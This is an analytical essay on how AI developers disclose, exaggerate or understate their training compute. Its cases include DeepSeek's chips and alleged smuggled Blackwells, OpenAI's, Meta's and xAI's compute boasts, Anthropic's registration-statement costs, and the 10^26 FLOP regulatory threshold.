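### Did DeepSeek have more chips than it disclosed?

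DeepSeek almost certainly had more chips than the 2,048 H800s it reported using to train V3. This doesn't contradict the V3 report, because DeepSeek never said that those were all the chips it had. High-Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, had already described a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, older Nvidia chips that it bought before the US restricted exports. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, DeepSeek acknowledged using A100s for preparatory experiments with a smaller model.

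Outsiders have claimed much more. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips of various kinds. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that the company had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. The official did not publish evidence for these claims. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s.

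If the SemiAnalysis estimate of 50,000 chips is right, those chips could supply 438 million GPU-hours in a year, and V3's final run would have used 0.6% of them. The rest could have gone to experiments, other models and serving customers. Refuting the V3 figure therefore requires evidence about that run, such as records showing more tokens or different chips, rather than a count of all the chips DeepSeek owns.

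The technology outlet The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was building its next model with thousands of chips that smugglers had taken apart abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and called it "far-fetched", according to China Money Network.

Other estimates make large-scale diversion seem more plausible. Сизов (2026), in *Забороненічіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. These national totals show that a determined company could probably have obtained a few thousand chips,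 but they aren't evidence either way on whether DeepSeek did.

### Traces of Blackwell in the weights

The best evidence so far comes from the models themselves. Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, on 12 November 2026. Before training starts, a developer fills a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes the numbers but leaves some traces of the originals. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of random seed and layout for ones that reproduced those traces.

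Six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper. I find it hard to see how this could be a coincidence. In a search that large, the best chance match should reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands out from random variation), but the strongest match for each model ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also correctly identified the hardware of all 24 models whose developers had publicly named it.

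The fingerprint identifies only the chip that created a model's starting numbers, which is less than the headlines suggested. A company could then train the model on another type of chip, although that would be odd. The fingerprint also cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, because a company might have rented them abroad. Specially configured AMD hardware could leave the same pattern, although DePue ruled that out for V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five models. AMD's chips are also under US export restrictions.

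The analysis doesn't settle the older argument about whether DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, as it said. V3 matches Hopper chips, which fits that claim, but H100s are also Hopper chips and would produce the same result.

Estimates by Unemployment Labs lend some indirect support to DeepSeek's V3 figures. It estimated how many chips each run needed from the model's active parameters and training tokens, assuming 35% utilisation for two or three months. The estimate for V3 is 2,000 to 2,500 chips, and DeepSeek disclosed 2,048. For V4-Pro, the largest V4 model, the estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells, with a range of 750 to 6,000. Those are small clusters by American standards, and 2,500 chips would be just over 0.1% of the two million in Epoch AI's estimate.

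An official's claim and the technical evidence agree most closely in the case of Moonshot's Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, said in a social-media post (Stan, 2026, *White House*) that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, a Blackwell chip, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Four months later K3's fingerprint matched either the GB200 or the GB300. This supports Kratsios on the type of chip, but his claims about the purchase and about Thailand still rest on what US officials say they know.

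### What DeepSeek left out of the V4 report

DeepSeek's V3 report gives the GPU-hours in the abstract and the cost in the introduction, and has a separate section on compute clusters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives neither hours nor cost in its abstract or introduction, and its table of contents lists no section on clusters. The description of the training setup covers batch sizes and learning rates but doesn't name a chip.

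Yet DeepSeek didn't hide V4's training compute. It published the active parameters and the training tokens, so anyone can do the multiplication:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

None of these totals would be evidence that a developer had broken export controls. DeepSeek's disclosed cluster of 2,048 H800s could have trained V4-Pro in about five and a half months at the utilisation it achieved on V3, and V4-Pro came out 16 months after V3. The FLOP total alone would therefore give readers no reason to suspect that DeepSeek used banned chips, but a mention of "GB200" in the report would.

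DeepSeek's choice of what to publish also helps separate this motive from commercial secrecy. A company worried about rivals would first hide its architecture and the size of its dataset. DeepSeek explained its architecture in detail, gave the token counts and released the weights, but left out the hardware. That omission fits a worry about export controls better than a worry about competitors, though it isn't proof. DeepSeek may have had a more ordinary reason, or it may have learned from V3 that publishing a chip count and a cost brings two years of accusations.

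The summary table in the Unemployment Labs analysis allows a rough check on whether other companies behave the same way. Of the five models that match Hopper, it marks three, V3 and two of Moonshot's, as having a chip that the developer disclosed. It marks none of the six Blackwell models that way. Developers seem to name the H800, which was once legal, but not chips that were never legal. The sample is only eleven models, though, and DePue may have noted the H800 disclosures mainly because his method can't identify that chip by itself.

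A proper test would count how often Chinese papers named their hardware before and after the first export controls in October 2022. These eleven models all came later, so they can't show how often papers did so before the controls. Single examples of openness are easy to find. The paper on GLM-130B, a model from Tsinghua University and the company now called Z.ai, appeared in the same week as the controls and named a cluster of 96 Nvidia servers with eight A100s each. The test would also need American papers for comparison, because US developers disclose less than they used to as well, and export controls don't explain that change.

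### Reasons to talk about chips

Chinese developers also have reasons to say which chips they used. Beijing wants the country to depend less on Nvidia, and a company that trains a good model on Chinese chips can expect credit for it at home. Saying so would also reassure customers who fear that the next American rule will cut off the company's chip supply.

In January 2026 Z.ai announced that it had trained an image model, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. Meituan, a delivery company that also develops AI, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on "AI ASIC superpods". An ASIC is a chip for a narrow range of tasks, so the phrase implies that the chips weren't Nvidia's GPUs, but it doesn't identify their maker. DePue found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, which is consistent with Meituan's account. The newest models he could read from Z.ai's main GLM family matched Nvidia's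 Hopper chips. This doesn't contradict the announcement about GLM-Image, which is a different model, but it suggests that Z.ai hadn't moved all its training to Huawei chips.

Claims about Chinese chips need careful reading, because a company can use them for several jobs:

- **Running a finished model.** This takes far less coordination between chips than training does.
- **Post-training.** *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) concerns post-training of the DeepSeek-V4 models on a large Ascend system. Someone else had already done the pre-training.
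- **Pre-training from scratch.** This is the hardest job, and the one that would show that a developer can do without Nvidia.

In its V4 report, DeepSeek describes testing a method for overlapping computation and communication on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips. It measured the speed-up when running models and when generating answers for reinforcement learning. The code it released for the method is for Nvidia chips. DeepSeek never wrote that Huawei's chips trained V4, but a hasty reader could conclude that they did.

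Investors want evidence of capacity, and a developer can provide it by disclosing its spending without mentioning chips. An export official learns much less from a budget than from a chip inventory. At the rental prices that Denain and Wu used, the yearly R&D compute spending in Z.ai's listing documents ($216 million) would be enough to rent between 8,200 and 16,400 H100-class chips for a year, and MiniMax's ($141 million) between 5,400 and 10,700. Chinese rental prices may differ, so these numbers are rough.

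The two pressures can therefore affect different figures from the same company. MiniMax has reason to show shareholders a large budget and to leave the chips out of its technical reports. Its M3 model matched Blackwell in June 2026, five months after the company listed its shares. Shareholders might have mixed feelings about that, because Blackwells make better models but a company that depends on them could lose access at short notice.

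### Who else benefits?

US officials and American developers also have a stake in how the public reads DeepSeek's figures. Officials who favour export controls can cite a large hidden stock of chips as evidence that the controls leak and need tightening. If DeepSeek secretly had as many chips as its American competitors, its success need not embarrass those that spent far more.

A low figure for DeepSeek's chips is more useful to critics of the controls, because it suggests that the policy can't work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* takes roughly this view, arguing that V3 shows hardware controls can't completely stop a country from building near-frontier models. But supporters of the controls can accept a low figure too. The same paper quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" for the company and that money never was. Anthropic's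 chief executive responded to DeepSeek's success with an essay in favour of controls. Since either side can argue its case from a low or a high figure, someone's view on export controls is a poor guide to how many chips they will say DeepSeek had.

Nvidia's interest is easier to identify, since it wants to sell to China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has warned that the controls encourage Chinese competitors, and after the accusation against Moonshot he argued for embracing Chinese AI instead of banning it. Successful models trained on Huawei chips strengthen his case against the controls, while models trained on smuggled Blackwells weaken it and, as Сизов points out, could expose Nvidia to liability for breaking export rules. Nvidia therefore had good reason to call the smuggling report far-fetched, whether or not it was. Huawei, by contrast, gains from boasts about Chinese chips and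 from controls that keep its main rival out of the market.

With this many interested parties, it makes sense to give most weight to evidence that outsiders can check. Kratsios relied on US intelligence, which nobody outside the government can inspect. DePue used to work for OpenAI, which competes with all four companies he accuses of having Blackwell chips, but anyone can download the same weights and repeat his analysis.

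## Why would a developer want its compute to look large?

AI companies regularly announce how many chips they have installed, how many gigawatts their data centres can draw and how many billions they will spend. They expect large figures to impress people, usually investors or the researchers they want to hire, and sometimes customers, journalists and rivals. They publish these figures even though legal thresholds and export controls give them reasons to understate their compute or keep quiet about it.

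### Compute as a promise of revenue

In January 2026 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, published a post comparing the company's compute with its revenue. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same period its annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar argued that OpenAI would have grown faster with more compute.

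An investor who believes that more compute leads to more revenue will see every new data centre as a sign of future sales. But more revenue could also lead to more compute, since a company with more paying users needs more chips to serve them and can afford to rent them. Three yearly data points are too few to distinguish the two explanations, and both are probably true.

In April 2026, OpenAI sent investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame". Kim reports in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* that the company was planning for 30 gigawatts by 2030 and had already identified more than 8. OpenAI estimated the capacity of its main competitor, Anthropic, at 1.4 gigawatts for 2025, 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. It told investors that its own growth was "materially ahead and widening".

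OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts for 2025 is fairly plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which is more tentative than Epoch's usual data work, converts it into the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips, up from 400,000 a year earlier. The conversion can't confirm OpenAI's figure because it starts from it, but the result is consistent with OpenAI's reported spending. Press reports put its cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion, which is a normal rental price of roughly $1.75 to $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent if capacity grew steadily through the year.

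OpenAI doesn't seem to have understated Anthropic's compute either. It put Anthropic's 2025 capacity at almost three-quarters of its own, although Anthropic's reported cloud bill was a little over 40% of OpenAI's.

The claim that OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is widening has not held up well. By May, some outside forecasters expected each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts at the end of 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year in November and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI may still have more compute, but the gap appears to be closing.

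A large figure can also put investors off. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had benefited from looking disciplined. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had encouraged the comparison by complaining in December 2025 of companies that were "YOLO-ing" and, in February, describing Anthropic as spending somewhat less than some others. OpenAI sent its memo in the same month as the Bloomberg report, so it may have been defending commitments it couldn't easily undo.

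### Chips for each researcher

Final training runs take only a minority of R&D compute spending, so a researcher choosing between job offers has little use for the FLOP total of a company's latest model. They would rather know how many chips they could use for their own experiments.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made the company's compute part of his pitch to recruits in July 2025, when he was hiring for a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. SemiAnalysis put the typical offer at $200 million over four years, but Zuckerberg disputed the figures when asked about reports of such packages. According to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*, he called having the most compute per researcher a strategic advantage, both for the work and for attracting talent, and thought journalists had under-reported it as a reason people joined.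 He would have preferred that explanation to money whether or not it was true, so it's weak evidence of why anyone accepted.

Zuckerberg also promised the new team "unparalleled compute" on an earnings call on 30 July, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Meta's finance chief forecast another year of sharply rising capital spending. In a public letter the same day, *Personal Superintelligence* (Meta, 2025), Zuckerberg wrote of having the resources for "massive infrastructure" but gave no quantity. Later in the year, according to CTech, he said the team was building an "industry-leading amount of compute".

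A company can make its compute look large by advertising compute per researcher, which is higher if it employs fewer researchers. Suppose one laboratory has 200,000 chips and 200 researchers, and another has 1.7 million chips and 2,000 researchers. The smaller laboratory can advertise 1,000 chips per researcher against the larger one's 850, with less than an eighth of the hardware. Companies don't divide their chips equally, so a new recruit can't infer much from the average about how many chips they would get.

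Outsiders can't test Zuckerberg's ratio because Meta hasn't published how many chips the unit controls or how many people share them. Epoch AI estimates that Meta as a whole owned the equivalent of about 2.3 million H100s at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. But Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and outside estimates from mid-2025 put that work at about half of the total. Epoch AI concluded in September 2026 that the Superintelligence Labs were probably not the compute leader in 2025. "Unparalleled" was therefore probably an exaggeration for that year, although Zuckerberg was making a promise about the future and set no deadline.

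### The biggest machine in the world

A large data centre can bring a young company with few users press coverage long before its models do. Elon Musk's company xAI was barely a year old when it turned on its Colossus data centre in Memphis, which held 100,000 H100s, a number xAI soon doubled. In September 2024 Musk called Colossus "the most powerful AI training system in the world" and said that xAI had built it in 122 days, according to Fortune (2024). R&D World described the converted Electrolux factory, the temporary generators and the Tesla batteries that smoothed surges in power.

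The number of chips is believable. An H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws around 1.4 kilowatts, so 200,000 of them would need about 280 megawatts, and SemiAnalysis later put the site at about 300. Fortune also reported that no other single cluster had as many H100s at the time. The boast is plausible for one site, but a company's compute is spread over many. OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents in total by the end of 2024. A year later xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000, which probably put it fifth among the leading developers.

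Musk's claims about the next data centre were less accurate, because he described its future capacity as though it already existed. In January 2026 he announced that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Satellite images that Epoch AI studied that month suggested that the site had only enough cooling for about 350 megawatts. Epoch later estimated that the two Colossus sites together had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which the first site accounts for some 300,000. The remaining 250,000 would need less than 300 megawatts at the ratio of chips to power that Epoch worked out for OpenAI.

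He also made a rare claim about a particular model. In January 2025, he wrote that pre-training for Grok 3 was complete "with 10X more compute than Grok 2", as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* reported. xAI had published no figure for Grok 2, so readers could neither test the ratio nor use it to calculate Grok 3's compute. If Grok 2 took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, Grok 3's pre-training took 5 × 10^25, half of what would later be California's threshold, but if Grok 2 took 3 × 10^25, Grok 3's took 3 × 10^26.

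The press then made the run look bigger. Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI had used the original 100,000 chips, but *Grok 3 Scales Up*, written after the February launch, gives the infrastructure as 200,000 H100s, the size of the expanded cluster. It also notes that xAI had not disclosed the model's parameter count, training data or methods. Even without anyone lying, readers could get the impression that xAI had used 200,000 chips for the whole training run.

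The benefit to customers is less clear. A business that pays for an AI model cares whether it is good and available, and the size of the training cluster is poor evidence of either. Capacity to run the model for users is more relevant, as OpenAI argued in its April memo. OpenAI called compute "a product constraint" and said it could be generous with customers because it had planned ahead. Kim, who found the argument persuasive, added from his own experience that Anthropic's Claude often went down under heavy demand.

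### Can a large figure scare off rivals?

A company may decide not to compete at the frontier if it thinks it can never match the leaders' compute. Economists similarly argue that an established firm can discourage newcomers by building more factory capacity than it needs, provided it can't easily get rid of it afterwards. A long lease on a data centre therefore deters rivals better than a target for 2030, which a company can quietly drop.

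There is little sign that a show of compute deters the largest developers. Shortly after OpenAI's memo, Anthropic announced that it would spend more than $100 billion over ten years on up to 5 gigawatts of capacity from Amazon. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) read the deal as a signal that Anthropic would compete on infrastructure too. Companies take longer than a week or two to negotiate such a contract, so the memo can't have provoked the deal, but the memo evidently didn't discourage Anthropic from going ahead.

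Musk's clusters didn't deter rivals either. By May 2026 Anthropic had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, so Colossus 1 no longer indicates what xAI can train.

Smaller companies may respond differently, but any deterrent effect would be hard to detect, because start-ups that give up on frontier models rarely cite a competitor's press release as the reason. OpenAI more plausibly wrote its memo to influence investors who might otherwise have put their money into Anthropic. Losing that investment would hurt Anthropic even if the memo did not deter it from competing.

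### Why boast of gigawatts and not FLOP?

These boasts rarely include the training compute of a named model:

| Date | Claim | Quantity advertised | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | xAI has the most powerful training system | Chips at one site | Plausible for a single site |
| January 2025 | Grok 3 took ten times Grok 2's compute | Ratio between two models | Untestable |
| July 2025 | Meta has the most compute per researcher | Chips divided by staff | Untestable |
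| July 2025 | Meta's new team will have "unparalleled compute" | None | Probably exaggerated for 2025 |
| January 2026 | Colossus 2 is the first gigawatt cluster | Power | Exaggerated |
| April 2026 | OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 | Power | Broadly supported |
| April 2026 | OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is widening | Power | Probably exaggerated |
| April 2026 | Anthropic will spend over $100 billion with Amazon | Money and power | Spending confirmed in its share-sale filing |

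Only Musk's claim about Grok 3 concerns the training of a particular model, and he gave a ratio. OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 also fits the pattern, because its president, Greg Brockman, testified to the total without dividing it among models. These are well-known examples, not a random sample, so they can't show how often developers boast of FLOP. In at least one clear exception, Meta reported in 2024 that it had used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, and pointed out that this was almost 50 times the compute used for its largest Llama 2 model. But Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, and Meta had also published its parameter count and number of training tokens, so anyone could have worked out the figure.

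A developer that publicises its power capacity can impress investors while telling regulators and rivals very little. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents, at 40% utilisation, could perform about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year, which is 200 times California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Regulators already had no doubt that OpenAI could easily train a model above the threshold, and they can't tell from this figure whether a particular model crossed it. Rivals can't work out the size of a model's training dataset either, because they don't know what share of the capacity was used to train it.

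The protection is weaker when a company is known to be using one cluster to train one model. The original Colossus cluster could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a month, and outsiders knew roughly when Grok 3's pre-training had finished. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the first model in its dataset with an estimated total above 10^26, although xAI never gave a number. Musk probably revealed more about Grok 3 by boasting about his chips than he would have disclosed in a technical report.

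Reasons other than secrecy could also be enough to explain why developers talk about chips and power, though they might find it convenient that outsiders can learn so little from the figures. Investors want to know about capacity because chips that finish training one model can go on to train others or serve customers. Journalists can compare a gigawatt with the electricity demand of a city, while few readers have a sense of how large 10^26 operations is. A company can also announce a data centre years before any model trained in it exists.

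Withholding a FLOP figure does little to hide a developer's compute from rivals that own the chips it uses. Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also build AI models. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that these suppliers may "gain insight" into its compute requirements and use it in their competitive strategies.

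### What limits exaggeration

Past spending is hard to fake because someone else received the money. A developer that invented a $10 billion compute bill would have no supplier with matching sales, and its own accounts would not add up. Buildings, cooling units and power lines are also hard to fake because they are visible from above. Plans are much easier to inflate. A developer can announce 30 gigawatts by 2030, build half of it and blame the electricity grid for the shortfall.

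US securities law also limits exaggeration. A company that sells shares, whether in a private funding round or on the stock market, may not mislead buyers about facts that would matter to their decision. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when it completed effectively none and contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. A founder who invented a chip count for investors could face similar charges.

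Specific statements about the present carry the most legal risk. Courts usually treat vague praise as "puffery", which no reasonable investor would rely on, so "industry-leading" is safer than a false number. Forecasts are also fairly safe if the speaker believes them and warns that they may not come true. A careful lawyer would therefore worry more about OpenAI's 1.9-gigawatt figure than about its 30-gigawatt one, and hardly at all about Zuckerberg's "unparalleled". This may partly explain why the best-supported claim in the table is a precise one about the recent past.

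The rules tighten when a company first sells shares to the public. It must file a registration statement with the SEC, and investors who lose money because of a material error in it can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. Much of the pressure to be accurate comes from the threat of these lawsuits. The SEC doesn't vouch for the statement's accuracy, and Anthropic has to say so on the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

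### What Anthropic had to reveal

Anthropic filed that document on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. Until then outsiders had depended on leaks, and Epoch AI had to estimate the company's 2025 expenses partly from projections that Anthropic itself had labelled optimistic. The filing gave investors compute costs alongside revenue:

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
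|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 |
| April to June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.10 |
| July to September | $17.0 billion | almost $10 billion | about $1.70 |

The first-quarter cost is the half-year total of $8.945 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) minus Forlini's second-quarter figure. The third-quarter cost is Epoch AI's reading of the amended filing. Nobody has audited the interim accounts yet.

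Epoch AI compares Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter, close to $40 billion at a yearly rate, with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That is a roughly 92-fold increase in a little over three years, or slightly more than fourfold a year. A company seeking prestige could have published only that growth rate in a press release. In a registration statement, Anthropic also had to explain how the spending affected its profits. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as blaming mainly $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments, along with $2 billion of charges for a donation programme.

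Anthropic concedes that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts. About half of the quarter's spending was at these higher prices, so the amount of compute grew less than spending did. If the premium were 50%, the $5 billion spent on short-term compute would have bought only what $3.3 billion buys under a long contract. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, adds that the expensive compute was largely responsible for a fall in the company's adjusted operating margin from 19% to 15%.

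Anthropic's commitments for the future are much larger, at about $895 billion over roughly two decades, almost all of it for compute and infrastructure. The first version of the filing left that total blank, and Forlini had added up between $542 billion and $567 billion from that version. The individual contracts are easier to check than the total, because the suppliers have records of them too. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, lists at least $110 billion owed to Amazon by 2036, which is consistent with the deal Anthropic announced in April.

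An investor can see the $895 billion as a strength or a burden, since it is about 13 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. The company still has to earn or borrow the money, but Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), which used Anthropic as a test case, concluded that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to building more compute.

The compute figures that Rijo, Nolan and Forlini report from the filing are all in dollars and cover running Claude for customers as well as developing it, so they are almost useless for working out how much compute went into a particular model. A final training run of 10^26 FLOP, at $104 million to $208 million, would be about 1% to 2% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter. In December, Sam McCandlish said that most of the year's Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which outsiders could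 not have worked out from the accounts.

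## When does a small figure help a developer?

A small compute figure can impress people as much as a large one, provided the model is good. If two models do equally well on the same tests but one was trained with a third of the compute, the developer of that model presumably has better methods. Investors can then hope for higher margins, customers can hope for lower prices, and researchers can hope to work with colleagues they would learn from.

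The saving on the final training run hardly matters to a big company. At Denain and Wu's rental prices, halving the compute for a run of 10^26 FLOP would save at most about 1% of Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026. Skill at training with less compute is worth far more if it also lowers the cost of experiments and of running the finished models.

A model with a low training figure can still be expensive to run, though. Larkspur could train a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or one with 100 billion on 60 trillion tokens, which takes 3.6 × 10^25. If the two turned out equally capable, the smaller model would need 50% more compute to train but half as much for each token it produced for customers. With enough customers it would be more profitable, even though its higher training figure would make a less impressive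 efficiency claim.

A low figure also becomes ordinary quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model a year later with about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The figure also doesn't show where the saving came from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of each year's public methods and data. Between 2019 and 2025, better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold, so the split may differ at the frontier.

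### Efficiency or avoidance?

A company that wants to look efficient and a company that wants to avoid SB 53's duties both prefer a low figure, but they should behave differently. Lowering the figure from 9 × 10^25 FLOP to 3 × 10^25 makes a company look three times as efficient, but it doesn't help a company avoid the duties, because both figures are below California's threshold.

A company that trains models efficiently wants people to see its small compute figure next to strong test scores. A company avoiding regulation would prefer that its model look unremarkable and, even more, that legislators never question whether 10^26 FLOP is the right threshold. Both benefit from saying "under 10^26 FLOP", so readers can't infer the motive from the wording alone.

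### Two efficiency claims

DeepSeek's low cost figure for V3 gave American developers a reason to publish low figures too. In January 2025 Dario Amodei replied in an essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He declined to give an exact figure, and denied a rumour that the training had involved a larger or more expensive model.

Commentators had been comparing DeepSeek's $5.6 million with the billions that American companies spend. If Amodei's "a few" tens of millions for Sonnet means $20–50 million, his figure reduced the gap to a factor of between four and nine. He also argued that the cost of a given level of capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a cheaper model several months later was roughly what one should expect. At $2 per GPU-hour and 40% utilisation, $20–50 million buys 1.4–3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so readers could estimate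 Sonnet's training compute only roughly.

In mid-2024 Amodei had put the cost of a current model at around $100 million. The two figures may be for different models, so they needn't conflict. But he gave the larger one when people were asking how much money frontier models would require, and the smaller one after a competitor made American companies look wasteful.

The Italian IT company Engineering made a bolder comparison in its 2026 report on EngGPT2, the small open model that took 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP to train. It claimed that EngGPT2's results were comparable to those of established models in its class, with between a tenth and a sixth of the training data and compute. The compute claim is believable. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the 6ND formula gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about 13 times as much as EngGPT2. But Llama 3.1 came out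 in July 2024, and at sixfold a year, industry-wide gains in training efficiency could account for a gap of that size.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute used to train Claude models. He said that most of those released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities", and that many took considerably less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the same point in a post that day. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both statements by 机器之心, also reports Kaplan's prediction that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limits on its own research.

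According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes post-training. Reinforcement learning can take a large share of a modern model's compute, and California's definition counts it. Without the clarification, his description could have fitted a model over the threshold, such as one with 8 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training and 5 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning.

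He gave no total for any model and didn't identify the exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, a forum user who writes detailed compute estimates, pointed out to backslashN that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. He thought the same was probably true of Opus 5.5. He had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models used 3 × 10^26 FLOP for initial training alone, and he now thinks that may have been about four times too high. An overestimate like that would be the kind of error McCandlish was complaining about, though one forecaster's correction doesn't establish a general tendency.

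The statement also doesn't fully explain which compute Anthropic counted. Anthropic may or may not have included the compute it used to generate synthetic data, as the European Commission does. Nesov speculates that Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos model. If so, and if Anthropic left Mythos's compute out of the Opus total, the figure would understate the compute behind Opus's abilities.

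IT之家 reports that McCandlish thinks moving the regulatory threshold to 10^25 FLOP could bring more Claude models under regulation. At least some of those models must therefore have been trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

He was defending a framework that Anthropic (2026) had published in June. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Its duties would be much heavier than SB 53's. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that governments could stop the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe and impose penalties based on worldwide revenue.

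### Why did Anthropic say it?

McCandlish presented the disclosure as a correction for policymakers. He argued that compute is a worse guide to the pace of progress than people expect, because much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 on its own can miss capable models. He acknowledged that laboratories keep these figures secret for competitive reasons and that sharing them would do Anthropic some harm, but he thought the issue had become too important to stay silent about.

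Anthropic's record supports McCandlish. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it listed the 10^26 threshold among the things to build on, so its concern predates December. The timing also fits, because California's first review of the law's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. Officials who read McCandlish's post would find a good reason to lower the threshold, and a company hiding beneath it would not want to give them one.

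The disclosure is less useful to policymakers than it could have been, because someone choosing between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 as a new threshold would want to know where each model falls. The June framework also argued for a future capability threshold by saying that the FLOP needed for dangerous models "may fall". If Anthropic had already released a frontier model below 10^26 by then, citing it would have made that argument much stronger.

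Anthropic may also have wanted to look efficient. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though he can't see their training data. Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares to the public and reported a quarterly loss, which it blamed mainly on expensive compute. Potential investors would welcome news that it could build frontier models with small training runs.

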